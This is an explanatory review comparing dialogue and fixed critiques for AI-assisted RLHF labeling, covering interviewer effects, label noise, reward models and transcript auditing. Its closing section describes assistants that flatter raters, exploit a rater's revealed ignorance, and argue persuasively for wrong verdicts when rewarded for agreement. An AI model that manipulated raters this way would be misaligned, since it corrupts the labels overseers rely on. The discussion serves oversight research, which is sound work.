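Survey researchers have argued for decades about how much freedom to give interviewers. In a standardised interview, the interviewer reads every question exactly as written. If respondents ask what a word means, the interviewer tells them to use their own understanding. Floyd Fowler and Thomas Mangione, who defended this method in 1990, argued that it stops interviewers from influencing answers in different ways. *Quantitative conversations*, a study of rapport in standardised interviews, notes that Fowler and Mangione also argued that the method saves money, because interviews are shorter and interviewers need less training.

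Lucy Suchman and Brigitte Jordan objected to standardised interviews because people can understand the same words differently, so their answers may be reliable but not valid. They wanted interviewers to clear up misunderstandings as people do in ordinary conversation. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, give the example of someone who babysits for several families and is asked "did you have more than one job?" The US government's definition counts this as one job. A standardised interviewer is not allowed to say so, whereas a conversational interviewer reads the question and explains it in whatever words are needed.

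In a 1997 laboratory experiment, Schober and Conrad had people answer such questions about fictional characters, so the correct answers were known. In simple cases, answers were almost perfectly accurate in both kinds of interview. In complicated cases like the babysitter's, answers were almost 60% more accurate in conversational interviews, but these interviews took more than three times as long.

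They then tested the method on 227 members of the public, who answered the same ten questions twice, about a week apart. The first interview was standardised for everyone. The second was standardised for about half and conversational for the rest. People changed 22% of their answers when the second interview was conversational and 11% when it was standardised (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020, *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*).

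The conversational interviews would score worse on a simple test of consistency, but many of the changed answers were probably corrections. The interviewers also asked people who said they had bought something, such as furniture, exactly what they had bought. In the second interviews, 95% of the "yes" answers in the conversational group fitted the official definition, compared with 57% in the standardised group. A developer who re-labels old items with a new method should likewise check whether the changed labels are better before concluding that the method is inconsistent.

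Hubbard and colleagues later found a similar benefit for opinion questions, which are closer to many of the judgments in RLHF. They also tested how well interviewers read nonverbal signs of confusion. The less perceptive interviewers were less efficient because they more often gave definitions before respondents could speak, but this did not affect the quality of the answers.

### How much interviewers affect the answers

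The main fear about conversational interviewing was that answers would depend more on who asked the questions. *Collaborative Research*, a project description from the University of Michigan Institute for Social Research, reports that government agencies in particular hesitated to use the method for this reason and because it takes extra time.

Survey researchers use the intra-interviewer correlation, ρ, to measure the share of variation in answers that is associated with the interviewer. This share can be large even after careful training. *The influence of interviewers on survey responses among female sex workers* reports on 16 interviewers in Zambia who each conducted at least 60 interviews. The share was one-sixth on average and almost a third for questions about violence and psychological health.

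Answers collected by the same interviewer tend to share errors, so they tell a researcher less than the same number of independent answers would. A standard formula, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply to RLHF raters, shows by how much. If each interviewer questions n people, the researcher should divide the number of answers by

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

With 60 interviews each and ρ = 1/6, D is about 10.8, so 960 interviews would be worth about 89 independent ones.

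*Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) tested the fear that conversational interviewing increases interviewer effects, using a national face-to-face survey. Conversational interviewing produced better answers and did not often or substantially increase the intra-interviewer correlation. Where the correlation rose slightly, the gain in accuracy more than made up for it. *Nonresponse and measurement error variance among interviewers in standardized and conversational interviewing* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods in Germany and checked answers against official records. In both methods, interviewers differed mainly in the errors they introduced into the answers, and less in which people they persuaded to take part, so a script evidently does not stop interviewers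 from affecting what people say.

This is the best evidence that people can question others flexibly without making the results much more variable. However, the interviewers were all trying to convey the same official definitions. Conrad and Schober's *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality* describes the aim as standardising the meaning of questions while accepting that interviewers' behaviour will vary. Raters in a free-form dialogue have no agreed list of things to establish, so conversational interviewing is closer to a set protocol that requires every rater to find out whether Summary A is accurate but lets them choose how to ask.

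A survey respondent who has bought a lamp has no reason to persuade the interviewer that it counts as furniture, whereas RLHF rewards an AI assistant for answers that people approve of. The assistant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment often went along with participants' misunderstandings. If Ruth and Omar begin with different opinions, such an assistant may agree with both, which would increase the variation between their labels. The survey experiments cannot show how large this effect is.

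### How a shared text raises agreement

Survey designers can decide what counts as a job, so their definition is correct for their survey. But an AI's reading of a text can be wrong, and raters who all adopt it will agree more whether or not their labels have improved.

Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect in their experiment on labeling community conversations. Groups of five people each read an excerpt and chose the themes that applied. When people worked alone, all five in a group chose only 8% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When the software highlighted GPT-4's suggestions in advance, all five chose 38% of them.

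The suggestions also changed the apparent findings. People working alone found the theme "basing decisions on data" in 4 of 200 excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as text found it in 19. The team then scored GPT-4 against the majority labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is lowered by both missed and wrong labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions.

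GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so it had not become any better at the task. The experiment cannot show whose reading was more accurate, because the only answer key for these themes is people's judgments. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that high agreement is reassuring only if there is reason to think the AI's suggestions are more correct than people's own judgments.

Hiding the AI's verdict may reduce this problem, but a shared explanation can still increase agreement. In *ReasonScaffold* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026), four people labeled 500 remarks from conversations, then reconsidered each label after reading an AI's reasoning, which did not state the label the AI would choose. Average kappa between pairs of raters rose from 0.76 to 0.98 for whether a remark was positive, negative or neutral, and from 0.73 to 0.85 for whether it expressed an opinion.

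The first of these increases looks larger than it was. Raters revised only 0.74% of their labels on the positive-or-negative task, which could have raised the average agreement between two raters by at most 1.5 percentage points. That could produce such a large rise in kappa only if chance agreement was already about 93%, which would mean nearly all the remarks had the same label. If so, raters agreed on about 98% of remarks before they saw the AI's reasoning.

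Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava did not measure accuracy, and they warn that the reasoning may have given raters a shared bias. Raters changed labels in both directions, which makes a simple bias towards one label less likely. But the AI could have misread several remarks in different ways and persuaded everyone each time. No group reconsidered its labels without help, so some of the improvement may also have come from taking a second look.

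### A worked example

One format can produce higher agreement but less accurate labels than another, as an invented example shows. Suppose raters score many pairs of summaries on how much better one is than the other. The real differences in quality have a variance (a measure of how widely values are spread) of 0.20. The variances of independent errors can be added.

The AI's misconceptions cause an error with a variance of 0.02, which affects every rater in either format. The remaining errors depend on the format:

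- **Fixed critique:** whatever the critique leaves out or exaggerates adds 0.06, which is the same for all its readers. Each rater's own misreadings and tastes add another 0.10.
- **Free-form dialogue:** the rater's questions, the assistant's replies and the rater's conclusions together add 0.18, and this error is different in every session.

For a single label, the total error variance is:

fixed critique: 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.18

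dialogue: 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20

The fixed critique is slightly better. But if five raters judge each pair and the developer averages their scores, the individual errors shrink to a fifth while the shared ones stay the same:

fixed critique: 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.10/5 = 0.10

dialogue: 0.02 + 0.18/5 = 0.056

Dialogue now has little more than half the error. Yet raters who read the fixed critique agree more. The correlation between two raters' scores is the variance they have in common divided by the total variance, and their shared errors count as something they have in common:

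fixed critique: (0.20 + 0.02 + 0.06) / (0.20 + 0.18) = 0.74

dialogue: (0.20 + 0.02) / (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.55

A developer who chose the format with the higher correlation would get the less accurate average. The survey formula leads to the same conclusion, because raters who read the same critique are like respondents who had the same interviewer. With the fixed critique, the five labels are equivalent to only about 1.8 independent ones, compared with 3.6 with dialogue.

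The developer could also avoid shared errors without dialogue by having the AI write a fresh critique for each rater. The 0.06 would then be an individual error too.

| | Same critique for everyone | Fresh critique for each rater | Free-form dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error variance of one label | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Error variance of the average of two | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Error variance of the average of five | 0.10 | 0.052 | 0.056 |
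| Lowest possible with unlimited raters | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Correlation between two raters | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

In this example, fresh critiques are slightly more accurate than dialogue for any number of raters, though the gap shrinks as both approach the same limit. Fresh critiques are also easy to save, but the developer has five to inspect for each pair and can no longer correct a mistake for everyone by editing one text.

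These results depend on some of the invented figures more than others. The error specific to each dialogue could rise from 0.18 to 0.40 before the average of five labels became as inaccurate as with the shared critique. But dialogue would lose its advantage if the error common to all the dialogues rose from 0.02 to 0.08, which could happen if the assistant repeated a misconception to every rater who asked.

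Bowman and colleagues' results suggest that both situations occur, since combining assisted participants' votes helped much more on the story questions, where they could search the text, than on the exam questions. Dialogue may therefore scatter errors mainly when raters can check what the assistant says.

### When each item gets only one label

Many datasets do not have five labels per item to average. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out, for example, that one person rated each response in the HelpSteer dataset. With one label per item, the fixed critique has a small advantage in the worked example, and there are no labels from other raters to correct either format's mistakes.

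A reward model still averages across items, because it learns from thousands of them. The effect of errors on training therefore depends on whether the same mistake recurs from one item to the next. If one critique overlooks a wrong date and another makes too much of a clumsy sentence, the two errors are unrelated and tend to cancel out in training, even if each critique misled everyone who read it. If the critic overlooks invented facts in every summary, the errors all bias the labels in the same direction and don't cancel out.

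Free-form dialogue can also produce repeated errors. If most raters react to smooth writing as Omar did, they will miss the same kind of flaw in separate conversations. A developer should therefore look for patterns of error across items as well as disagreements between raters.

Some shared errors don't affect comparisons. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves their ranking unchanged. If a critique makes raters too generous to both summaries by the same amount, they will still choose the right one. The error would matter if the developer compared scores across prompts, for instance to select the best examples from a whole dataset.

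### Random errors mostly cost more data

Suppose 70% of careful raters would prefer Summary B, but one label in five comes out reversed at random. The share of labels for B falls to 62%:

(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.62

B still wins, as it would at any rate of random reversals below 50%. But its lead over an even split has fallen from 20 points to 12, so a developer needs about three times as many labels to be equally sure that B is ahead.

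The reward model's scores also move closer together. With the formula from the start of this reference, a 70% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.85 between the two scores, and a 62% preference to a gap of 0.49. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain that a standard reward model can represent disagreement only by shrinking this gap. It therefore treats careless mistakes and real differences in taste the same way.

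Fang and colleagues add that developers usually reduce split votes to a single majority label. A three-to-two vote then looks the same as a unanimous one. If dialogue produces more split votes, this practice discards much of the information in the extra labels. Training on the share of raters who chose each answer would preserve it.

Experiments with artificial errors confirm that reward models can tolerate a good deal of random noise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of a reward model's training labels with random ones, and the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. With entirely random labels, accuracy was 53.2%, close to guessing.

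Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed labels at random and measured the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. The gap halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for a small model, and 33% for a larger one. But reversing 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy on the usual test by only 0.9 points, which a developer would probably not notice.

Random noise can still do some harm beyond the need for more data. As Wu reversed more labels, the reward model's scores depended more on answer length. When half were reversed, the labels contained no information about which answers people preferred, yet the model tended to favour longer answers. Using it to choose the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than choosing at random, although the scores of the chosen answers kept rising.

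### Repeated errors become preferences

A repeated error is different because collecting more labels makes the reward model more certain of the wrong thing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work through the effect for stressed raters, and the same algebra applies to raters whom a critic misleads. Suppose the critic affects a fifth of the labels for some kind of comparison, and makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the answer with an invented fact. If raters would otherwise have split evenly, the overall preference for that answer becomes:

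0.50 + (0.20 × 0.15) = 0.53

A reward model that fits these labels scores the flawed answer only 0.12 higher than the sound one. Training the answer model to score well can then magnify this difference. Ideal training multiplies the odds of the flawed answer over the sound one by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ = 0.1, that factor is about 3.3. Real training will not match this exactly, but it can turn a bias too small to notice in the labels into an obvious one in the model's behaviour.

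Errors do the most damage when they affect close calls. Wu took the 30% of pairs whose answers had the most similar scores and reversed all their labels, which nearly destroyed the difference between preferred and rejected answers. Reversing the clearest 30% left it largely intact. Because Wu reversed every close call, the test is more like a critic that consistently favours the wrong answer than like conversations that go wrong in different ways.

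Software can find and discount some bad labels, but reversed labels on close calls are harder to correct. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested several such methods in simulations and found that none could undo these reversals, though its own method detected almost all of the clearest reversals. In the simulations, errors with a pattern were not always worse than random ones. When the features followed a symmetrical bell curve, the methods performed much the same whether errors were random or concentrated on comparisons with a particular irrelevant feature.

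No published study appears to have trained the same reward model once on labels from dialogue and once on labels from a fixed critique. The view that errors in dialogue labels would do less damage therefore rests on calculations and on experiments with artificial errors. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) comes closest, but it trains an AI critic alongside the answer model and uses an AI judge instead of human raters. In one experiment, the critic earned rewards for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, but it improved slowly because the judge was hard to convince even when the critic was right.

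## Can an outsider check how a label was reached?

To catch repeated errors before they reach a reward model, a developer has to find out how raters arrived at their labels. Free-form dialogue seems to make this easier than a fixed critique does. The transcript of Lena's session contains the assistant's false claim about the night bus, the paragraph she pasted in and the assistant's correction. If she had read a fixed critique instead, an auditor would have only the critique and her click on Summary B, and could not tell whether she had looked up paragraph nine or even finished reading.

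The objection is that transcripts take too long to read and still don't show when the rater decided. If three raters judge each of 1,000 pairs of summaries and all see the same critique of a pair, an auditor has 1,000 critiques to read. With dialogue, the auditor has 3,000 different conversations. Each contains only what the rater and the assistant wrote, so the auditor can't tell whether Lena made up her mind when she found the paragraph, when the assistant backed down, or before she asked anything.

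### What outsiders found in one set of transcripts

The sandwiching experiment is a good test of how useful transcripts are, because Recchia and colleagues used its transcripts to question the original explanation that participants succeeded through skilful questioning. Bowman and colleagues gave them the complete transcripts from the experiment and from a replication with a stronger assistant. The files marked where work on each question began and ended, so Recchia's team could compare how many messages participants sent when their final answer was right and when it was wrong.

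| | Average messages when right | Average messages when wrong | Odds of being right, per extra message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, original | 4.52 | 5.60 | 7% lower |
| Exam questions, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 | 15% lower |
| Story questions, original | 4.53 | 4.54 | No significant change |
| Story questions, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 | No significant change |

On the exam questions, participants were most accurate when they sent no messages. They were less accurate when they sent more than one message, and when they reset the conversation, one of the recommended strategies. This fits the rule Recchia and colleagues proposed, which was to answer the questions one knows and otherwise accept the assistant's answer. The rule would not have worked on the story questions, because nobody had time to read the whole story.

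A rough calculation shows that this simple rule could account for the entire gain on the exam questions. People working alone chose the right option out of four 57.2% of the time. If they knew some answers and guessed the others at random, they must have known about 43%. The assistant alone also scored 57.2%. Someone who answered the known 43% and accepted the assistant's answer to everything else would score:

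0.43 + (0.57 × 0.572) ≈ 0.76

The assisted participants scored 75.4%. This probably matches the calculation more closely than it should, since people can often rule out an option, and the assistant may have done worse on the questions that people found hard. For the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, somewhat below the 76.8% participants scored.

### Hard questions and long conversations

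An invented example tests the other explanation, that hard questions led to longer conversations. Suppose half the exam questions were easy. Participants sent an average of 3.5 messages on these and got 90% right. On the hard half they sent 6 messages and got 60% right. Suppose also that, among questions of the same difficulty, the length of the conversation made no difference. In 400 conversations there would be 300 right answers, 180 of them to easy questions, and 100 wrong answers, 20 of them to easy questions. The averages would be:

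when right: (180 × 3.5 + 120 × 6) / 300 = 4.5 messages

when wrong: (20 × 3.5 + 80 × 6) / 100 = 5.5 messages

These are almost exactly the averages in the original data, so difficulty alone could have produced the pattern.

Some evidence favours Recchia and colleagues' explanation. If difficulty were the only cause, hard story questions should also have led to longer conversations and more mistakes. The team found no such pattern, though the five-minute limit may have cut the longer conversations short. The pattern was also absent from Recchia and colleagues' own experiment with GPT-3.5, as their explanation predicts, since they chose obscure topics so that few participants would know the answers. But if nearly all the questions were hard, there was also little variation in difficulty to produce the pattern.

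The transcripts would support a better test. All four participants answered the same 100 assisted questions, so an analyst could check, for each question that only some got right, whether those who got it wrong had sent more messages. The published tests instead pool all the questions and treat 399 conversations as independent, although only four people produced them, so one talkative and inaccurate participant could have had a large effect on the results.

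Even a comparison within each question would leave some doubt, because a question that is easy for one person may be hard for another. The software saved each participant's final answer and confidence, but not what they would have answered before opening the chat. When someone answered without sending a message, the file does not show whether they knew the answer or guessed it. The transcripts gave reason to doubt the original explanation, which the saved labels alone could not have done, but they do not establish the new one.

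### Finding the moment that decided a label

Asking raters for their reasons fills part of this gap. When Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants had overcome GPT-3.5's initial mistake, they also had the participants' notes explaining their conclusions. These notes can reveal what a conversation does not, such as that a rater already knew the answer or clicked the wrong option.

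The reasons people give after making a choice can be unreliable. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers and, in 200 trials, secretly swapped their choice for the answer they had rejected. Some participants then justified the swapped answer with reasons drawn from that answer. Others did not point out the swap but gave reasons that fitted their original choice. A written reason may therefore be a defence of the label on the screen rather than an account of how the rater chose it.

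It is probably better to record changes of mind as they happen. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues had people film their screens while checking GPT-4's answers online. Participants used a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was, and moved it whenever they learned something that changed their view. An auditor could see which page was open at that moment. For some labels there was no such moment, as when one participant could not work out a legal question and reported having "no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

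The recordings were hard to turn into a list of actions. The team's first program captured only 24–30% of what people had done in three test videos, and most of what it listed was wrong. A later version that used a language model to read the screen seemed much better, but the team could not score it against the same test videos because its output was a different kind of record.

### Running a session again

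A transcript contains what the assistant replied on one occasion. To learn whether it would reply the same way again, an auditor has to run the assistant, which is often impossible. The assistant in the sandwiching experiment was a model that Anthropic had not otherwise published, so outsiders could read its replies but not run it. Companies also retire and update the models behind their products.

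If the model is still available, an outsider can set its temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words, to zero. The model should then always pick the most likely next word. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test of whether this makes answers repeatable. Researchers gave a large open model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

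The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Starting from 10²⁰, adding 0.1 and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the computer rounds the 0.1 away, but subtracting first gives 0.1. A server handles many people's requests together, and the size of the batch affects the order of its additions, so Lena's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply builds on that word.

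Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time from 26 to 42 seconds. In *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), LMSYS, which develops software for running language models, reports an average slowdown of about 34%. Its software can also repeat replies at higher temperatures if the user saves the seed, a number that determines the random choices. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is an engineering problem that developers can solve, not a fundamental limit of large models.

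These solutions mainly help developers who run the assistant on their own servers, and those developers must keep the hardware and software the same too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, found that changing the number or version of the processors can also alter replies. Models that reason at length before answering are especially sensitive, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

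Dialogue makes the problem worse because each question depends on the replies before it. Lena pasted paragraph nine into the chat because the assistant had made a false claim. If the assistant doesn't make that claim when an auditor reruns the dialogue, her next message no longer makes sense, and sending it anyway tests a conversation that wouldn't have happened. The risk of a changed reply also grows with the length of the dialogue. If each of six replies has an independent 90% chance of keeping its original meaning, the chance that all six do is only 53%.

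An auditor can avoid this problem by testing one reply at a time. The auditor gives the assistant the saved conversation up to one of Lena's questions, collects several new replies, then restores the original reply and moves on to her next question. This shows which replies depended on chance, and Lena does not have to come back. It cannot show what she would have asked after a different reply. With a fixed critique, an auditor can give the saved text to a new rater even after the developer has retired the model that wrote it.

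### Auditing thousands of transcripts

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) gives an idea of what it takes to audit conversations in bulk. It examines 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection whose contributors let researchers publish their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT. They were using ChatGPT for their own purposes, not labeling its output, but an auditor of rater sessions would face many of the same difficulties.

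Potts and Sudhof first read transcripts themselves, including 100 that both of them reviewed, to work out what kinds of failure to look for. They found that checking a single conversation properly could require extensive research, because users asked about difficult analysis, complicated code and obscure popular culture, sometimes in several languages. They often needed AI help to do it. They therefore supervised two AI annotators, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which labelled 1,000 transcripts, compared their disagreements and refined their instructions.

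The annotators still disagreed too often when they judged whole transcripts directly, so Potts and Sudhof split the work into two steps. AI models first tagged each turn with any of 63 signals, such as a user expressing frustration or the AI acknowledging a correction. Each annotator then judged the conversation from a short report of these tags, without rereading it. The team measured agreement on 10,000 transcripts:

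| What the annotators read | Agreement on whether and how visibly the AI had failed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 86% | 0.62 |
| Report of signals only | 94% | 0.84 |
| Both | 91% | 0.77 |

This improvement resembles what happens when raters share a fixed critique. Both annotators read the same report, which combined their own tags with those of a third model, so a mistake in the report could mislead both. The figures measure the annotators' agreement with each other, not with human verdicts. Agreement fell when the annotators could also see the transcript, perhaps because it distracted them or because it contained real complications that the report had left out.

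The study also suggests that an auditor cannot rely on raters to reveal failures. The annotators found a failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign of a problem. When users sent more than one message, that share was still 50%. A search for complaints and corrections would find Lena's session, which ended well, but miss Omar's, in which the assistant answered truthfully and Omar never learned of the error.

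An AI auditor checking AI-assisted labels may also share a misconception with the answer model and the assistant, in which case all three will approve the same false claim. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their annotators were much more capable than the older ChatGPT models in the transcripts, and that an auditor of the newest models would not have this advantage. When they had current models answer 2,000 of the old requests, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to below 10%. But Claude Opus 4.6 both wrote some of these answers and judged them, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes.

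An AI auditor from another developer should help, since Tan and colleagues found that models from different developers often make different errors. People also need to check some of the transcripts that the auditor passes, because checking only those it flags would not reveal the bad labels it misses. If they draw 300 of the passed transcripts at random and find no bad labels, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the passed labels are bad, provided the checkers would have recognised a bad label.

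Other traceability tools from 2026 also have trouble showing that their output is correct. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (Li, Li and Cheng, 2026) links each label for an AI agent's action to the events that support it. Two separate runs of an AI annotator on 32 customer-service records had an overlap of 0.982 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap fell to 0.798 when the runs also had to cite the same surrounding evidence, and rose to 0.986 when the team merged all the labels into one, which would make them useless. Li and colleagues had no human reference, and they warn that mistakes common to both runs do not lower the score. Linking a label to its evidence is still useful because a person can then check the label without searching the whole record.

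In *LLMography* (Bousmah, 2026), an AI model reads a conversation and scores its "auditability" out of 100. The average was 72.8 across reports on 19 engineering students' conversations, but nobody independently checked the scores. A high score might mean that a conversation is well documented, but an auditor can't tell from it whether the resulting label is right.

### A record for one label

A useful record should let an auditor answer specific questions without reconstructing the whole session. Lena's might look like this:

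| Entry | Lena's record | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment before help | Summary A, 60% confident | Whether the session changed her mind |
| Full transcript | Every message in order, with any resets marked | What the assistant told her, and which earlier messages it could see |
| Model and settings | Exact version, instructions, temperature, seed, server software and hardware | Whether anyone can run the replies again |
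| Discarded replies | None, but the software would have kept any that she regenerated | Whether she kept trying until she got a reply she liked |
| Timestamps | Six minutes from first question to label, with the article open for two | Whether she had time to check |
| Deciding evidence | Paragraph nine, which she marked when her confidence in B rose from 40% to 95% | Where to look first |
| Second verdict | Another rater, who had the article and the transcript but not her label, chose B | Whether the same material leads someone else to the same label |

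A record of participants' answers before they got help would have resolved much of the uncertainty about the sandwiching experiment, because an analyst could have separated the questions participants could already answer from those on which they followed the assistant.

A transcript that omits discarded replies can hide a biased search. Recchia and colleagues' software let participants regenerate a reply. If an assistant makes a false claim one time in five, a rater who generates five independent replies has a 67% chance of seeing that claim at least once. If the rater kept a reply containing the claim and the software saved only that reply, an outsider couldn't tell that the assistant usually doesn't make the claim.

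The second verdict isn't fully independent, because Lena's transcript ends with the assistant agreeing with her. This could sway the second rater even if Lena had misread the paragraph. A developer could ask the second rater to judge from the article first and read the transcript afterwards. Doing this for every label would nearly double the labeling work, so it makes more sense to do it for a random sample and for the labels that raters changed after talking to the assistant.

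Most of these entries would also improve the record of a fixed critique. If Ruth states her judgment before reading the critique and marks the sentence that decided the matter, an auditor has far more to examine than a click. The record would still be much shorter than a transcript.

### What the record reveals about the rater

A detailed record contains information about the rater as well as the assistant. The rater's questions show what they don't know, their messages may contain personal opinions, and the timestamps show when and how fast they work. An employer could use this information to decide the rater's pay or whether to keep them. Screen recordings can also capture private messages and passwords.

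Small studies make anonymity difficult. Bowman and colleagues thanked their ten participants by name and published several of their conversations, so readers know that each conversation came from one of ten named people. Bousmah recommends removing names, contact details and passwords before releasing conversations. Bousmah also recommends obtaining written consent, though the students in that study had agreed only orally.

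Removing every identifier would prevent an auditor from telling whether one rater produced a cluster of bad labels. A developer can instead replace names with codes, keep the key separately, and let auditors read the full transcripts without publishing them. But a code identifies a rater reliably only if the same person does all the work under that account. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, which allowed substitutes, at least one participant handed the task to someone else.

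Raters should know before they start what the software saves, who can read it and when the developer will delete it. Promising them that nobody will use their questions to assess their performance would also help. Otherwise raters may avoid questions that could make them look ignorant, such as what a "feasibility study" is, and lose one of the main benefits of being able to ask.

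## Can a model learn to exploit a rater it talks to?

Questions that would show an employer what a rater doesn't know also show the assistant during the session. If Ruth asks what a "feasibility study" is, a good assistant can explain the term, but a badly trained one could take her question as a sign that she won't notice a false claim about the study. Whether a model learns to do this depends mainly on what its training rewards.

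### What training rewards

In the simplest arrangement, the labels train the answer model but not the assistant. When Ruth chooses Summary B, her choice does not change the assistant she questioned. It may still make mistakes or agree with her too readily because of its earlier training, but her label does not reward it for doing so.

An assistant could learn to exploit a rater if it is rewarded when the rater agrees with it. A developer might set up this reward unintentionally. Suppose one model writes Summary A and answers the rater's questions about it. If the developer trains the model on the whole session, a label for A rewards everything the model told the rater. Keeping whichever version of the assistant raters find most convincing has a similar effect.

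The developer can instead use items with known answers and reward the assistant when the rater's final label is correct. To compare the two rewards, suppose each item has two possible verdicts and the assistant recommends the right one with probability q. The rater accepts a right recommendation with probability a and a wrong one with probability b. Then:

chance that the rater agrees with the assistant = qa + (1 − q)b

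chance that the rater's label is correct = qa + (1 − q)(1 − b)

Agreement and a correct label both become more likely when the assistant explains a right verdict well. If it defends a wrong verdict well, b rises, so agreement becomes more likely and a correct label less likely. The table uses invented figures for an assistant that is right 80% of the time.

| How the assistant behaves | Rater accepts a right verdict | Rater accepts a wrong verdict | Rater agrees with the assistant | Rater's label is correct |
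|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 40% | 80% | 84% |
| Argues more persuasively for every verdict | 95% | 70% | 90% | 82% |
| Volunteers evidence against its own verdict | 90% | 20% | 76% | 88% |

A reward for agreement favours the more persuasive assistant, even though that assistant makes the labels worse than they were before training. If the reward is for accuracy instead, training favours the assistant that volunteers contrary evidence.

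### What a conversation adds

A fixed critique has to persuade every rater with the same words. Omar might accept a critique that plays down the error in Summary A, but Lena would look up paragraph nine. In separate conversations, an assistant could talk to Omar about coverage and answer Lena more carefully. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, lists such tailoring among the reasons that language models might be persuasive. It adds that a model can gather information about people by asking them questions.

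Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much more a conversation persuades than a written message. Their experiments involved 76,977 people in the UK, who rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Most then talked to an AI instructed to change their minds, while some read a 200-word message written by the same kind of AI. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. For both models, the average shift in opinion was about 7 points with the message and a little over 10 with the conversation.

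Tailoring does not seem to explain much of this. Giving the AI information about a participant, such as age, politics and reasons for their initial opinion, added only 0.43 points on average. But every AI in that comparison could respond to what the participant wrote, so the figure does not measure the effect of adapting during the conversation.

The amount of information mattered more. Across the persuasion strategies compared, each extra factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The conversations lasted seven turns on average, so participants probably read far more than 200 words. Some of the advantage over the written message may therefore be due to length.

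A later experiment supports this explanation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against it. The AI's replies had averaged 294 words in an earlier round. When the team limited them to about 50 words and slowed them to human writing speed, the AI lost 4.2 points of persuasive effect and tied with the debaters. A fixed protocol that caps reply length might therefore make an assistant less persuasive, though it would also weaken good explanations.

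Unlike paid raters, these participants were giving opinions on policy questions, which have no correct answer, and had no reason to look for mistakes. A rater who has the article and earns a bonus for accuracy should be harder to sway.

Supporters of dialogue can also reply that questions expose bluffs. In Khan and colleagues' study, dishonest consultants became less persuasive to AI judges as the questioning went on. Some people in Recchia and colleagues' experiment reached the right answer by drawing out contradictions.

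But an assistant that backs down was not necessarily bluffing. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that asking "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of models' answers, although the question contains no evidence. If Lena asks this about the night bus and the assistant changes its answer, she learns that it is unreliable but not what the council approved. Training could also produce assistants that contradict themselves less often when they are wrong, which would make their bluffs harder to detect.

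### Selecting consultants for persuasiveness

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested the effect of selecting an AI's arguments for persuasiveness. Before each turn, the AI expert wrote several versions of its argument, often 16. A language model that could not read the story then picked the version most likely to convince the judge. This selection did not retrain the expert or use the correct answers.

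Selection helped consultants defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones. The judge's accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive, even though an AI questioner challenged them between rounds. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at arguing for correct answers, which left more room to improve at arguing for wrong ones.

In debates, the same selection raised the judge's accuracy. Only one debater can win, so if both become better writers, the improvements tend to cancel out. The debater with the right answer can still use better evidence, and this advantage grew as the debaters became more skilled. Rewarding an AI for winning a rater's agreement may therefore be less dangerous if a second AI earns the same reward for exposing its mistakes.

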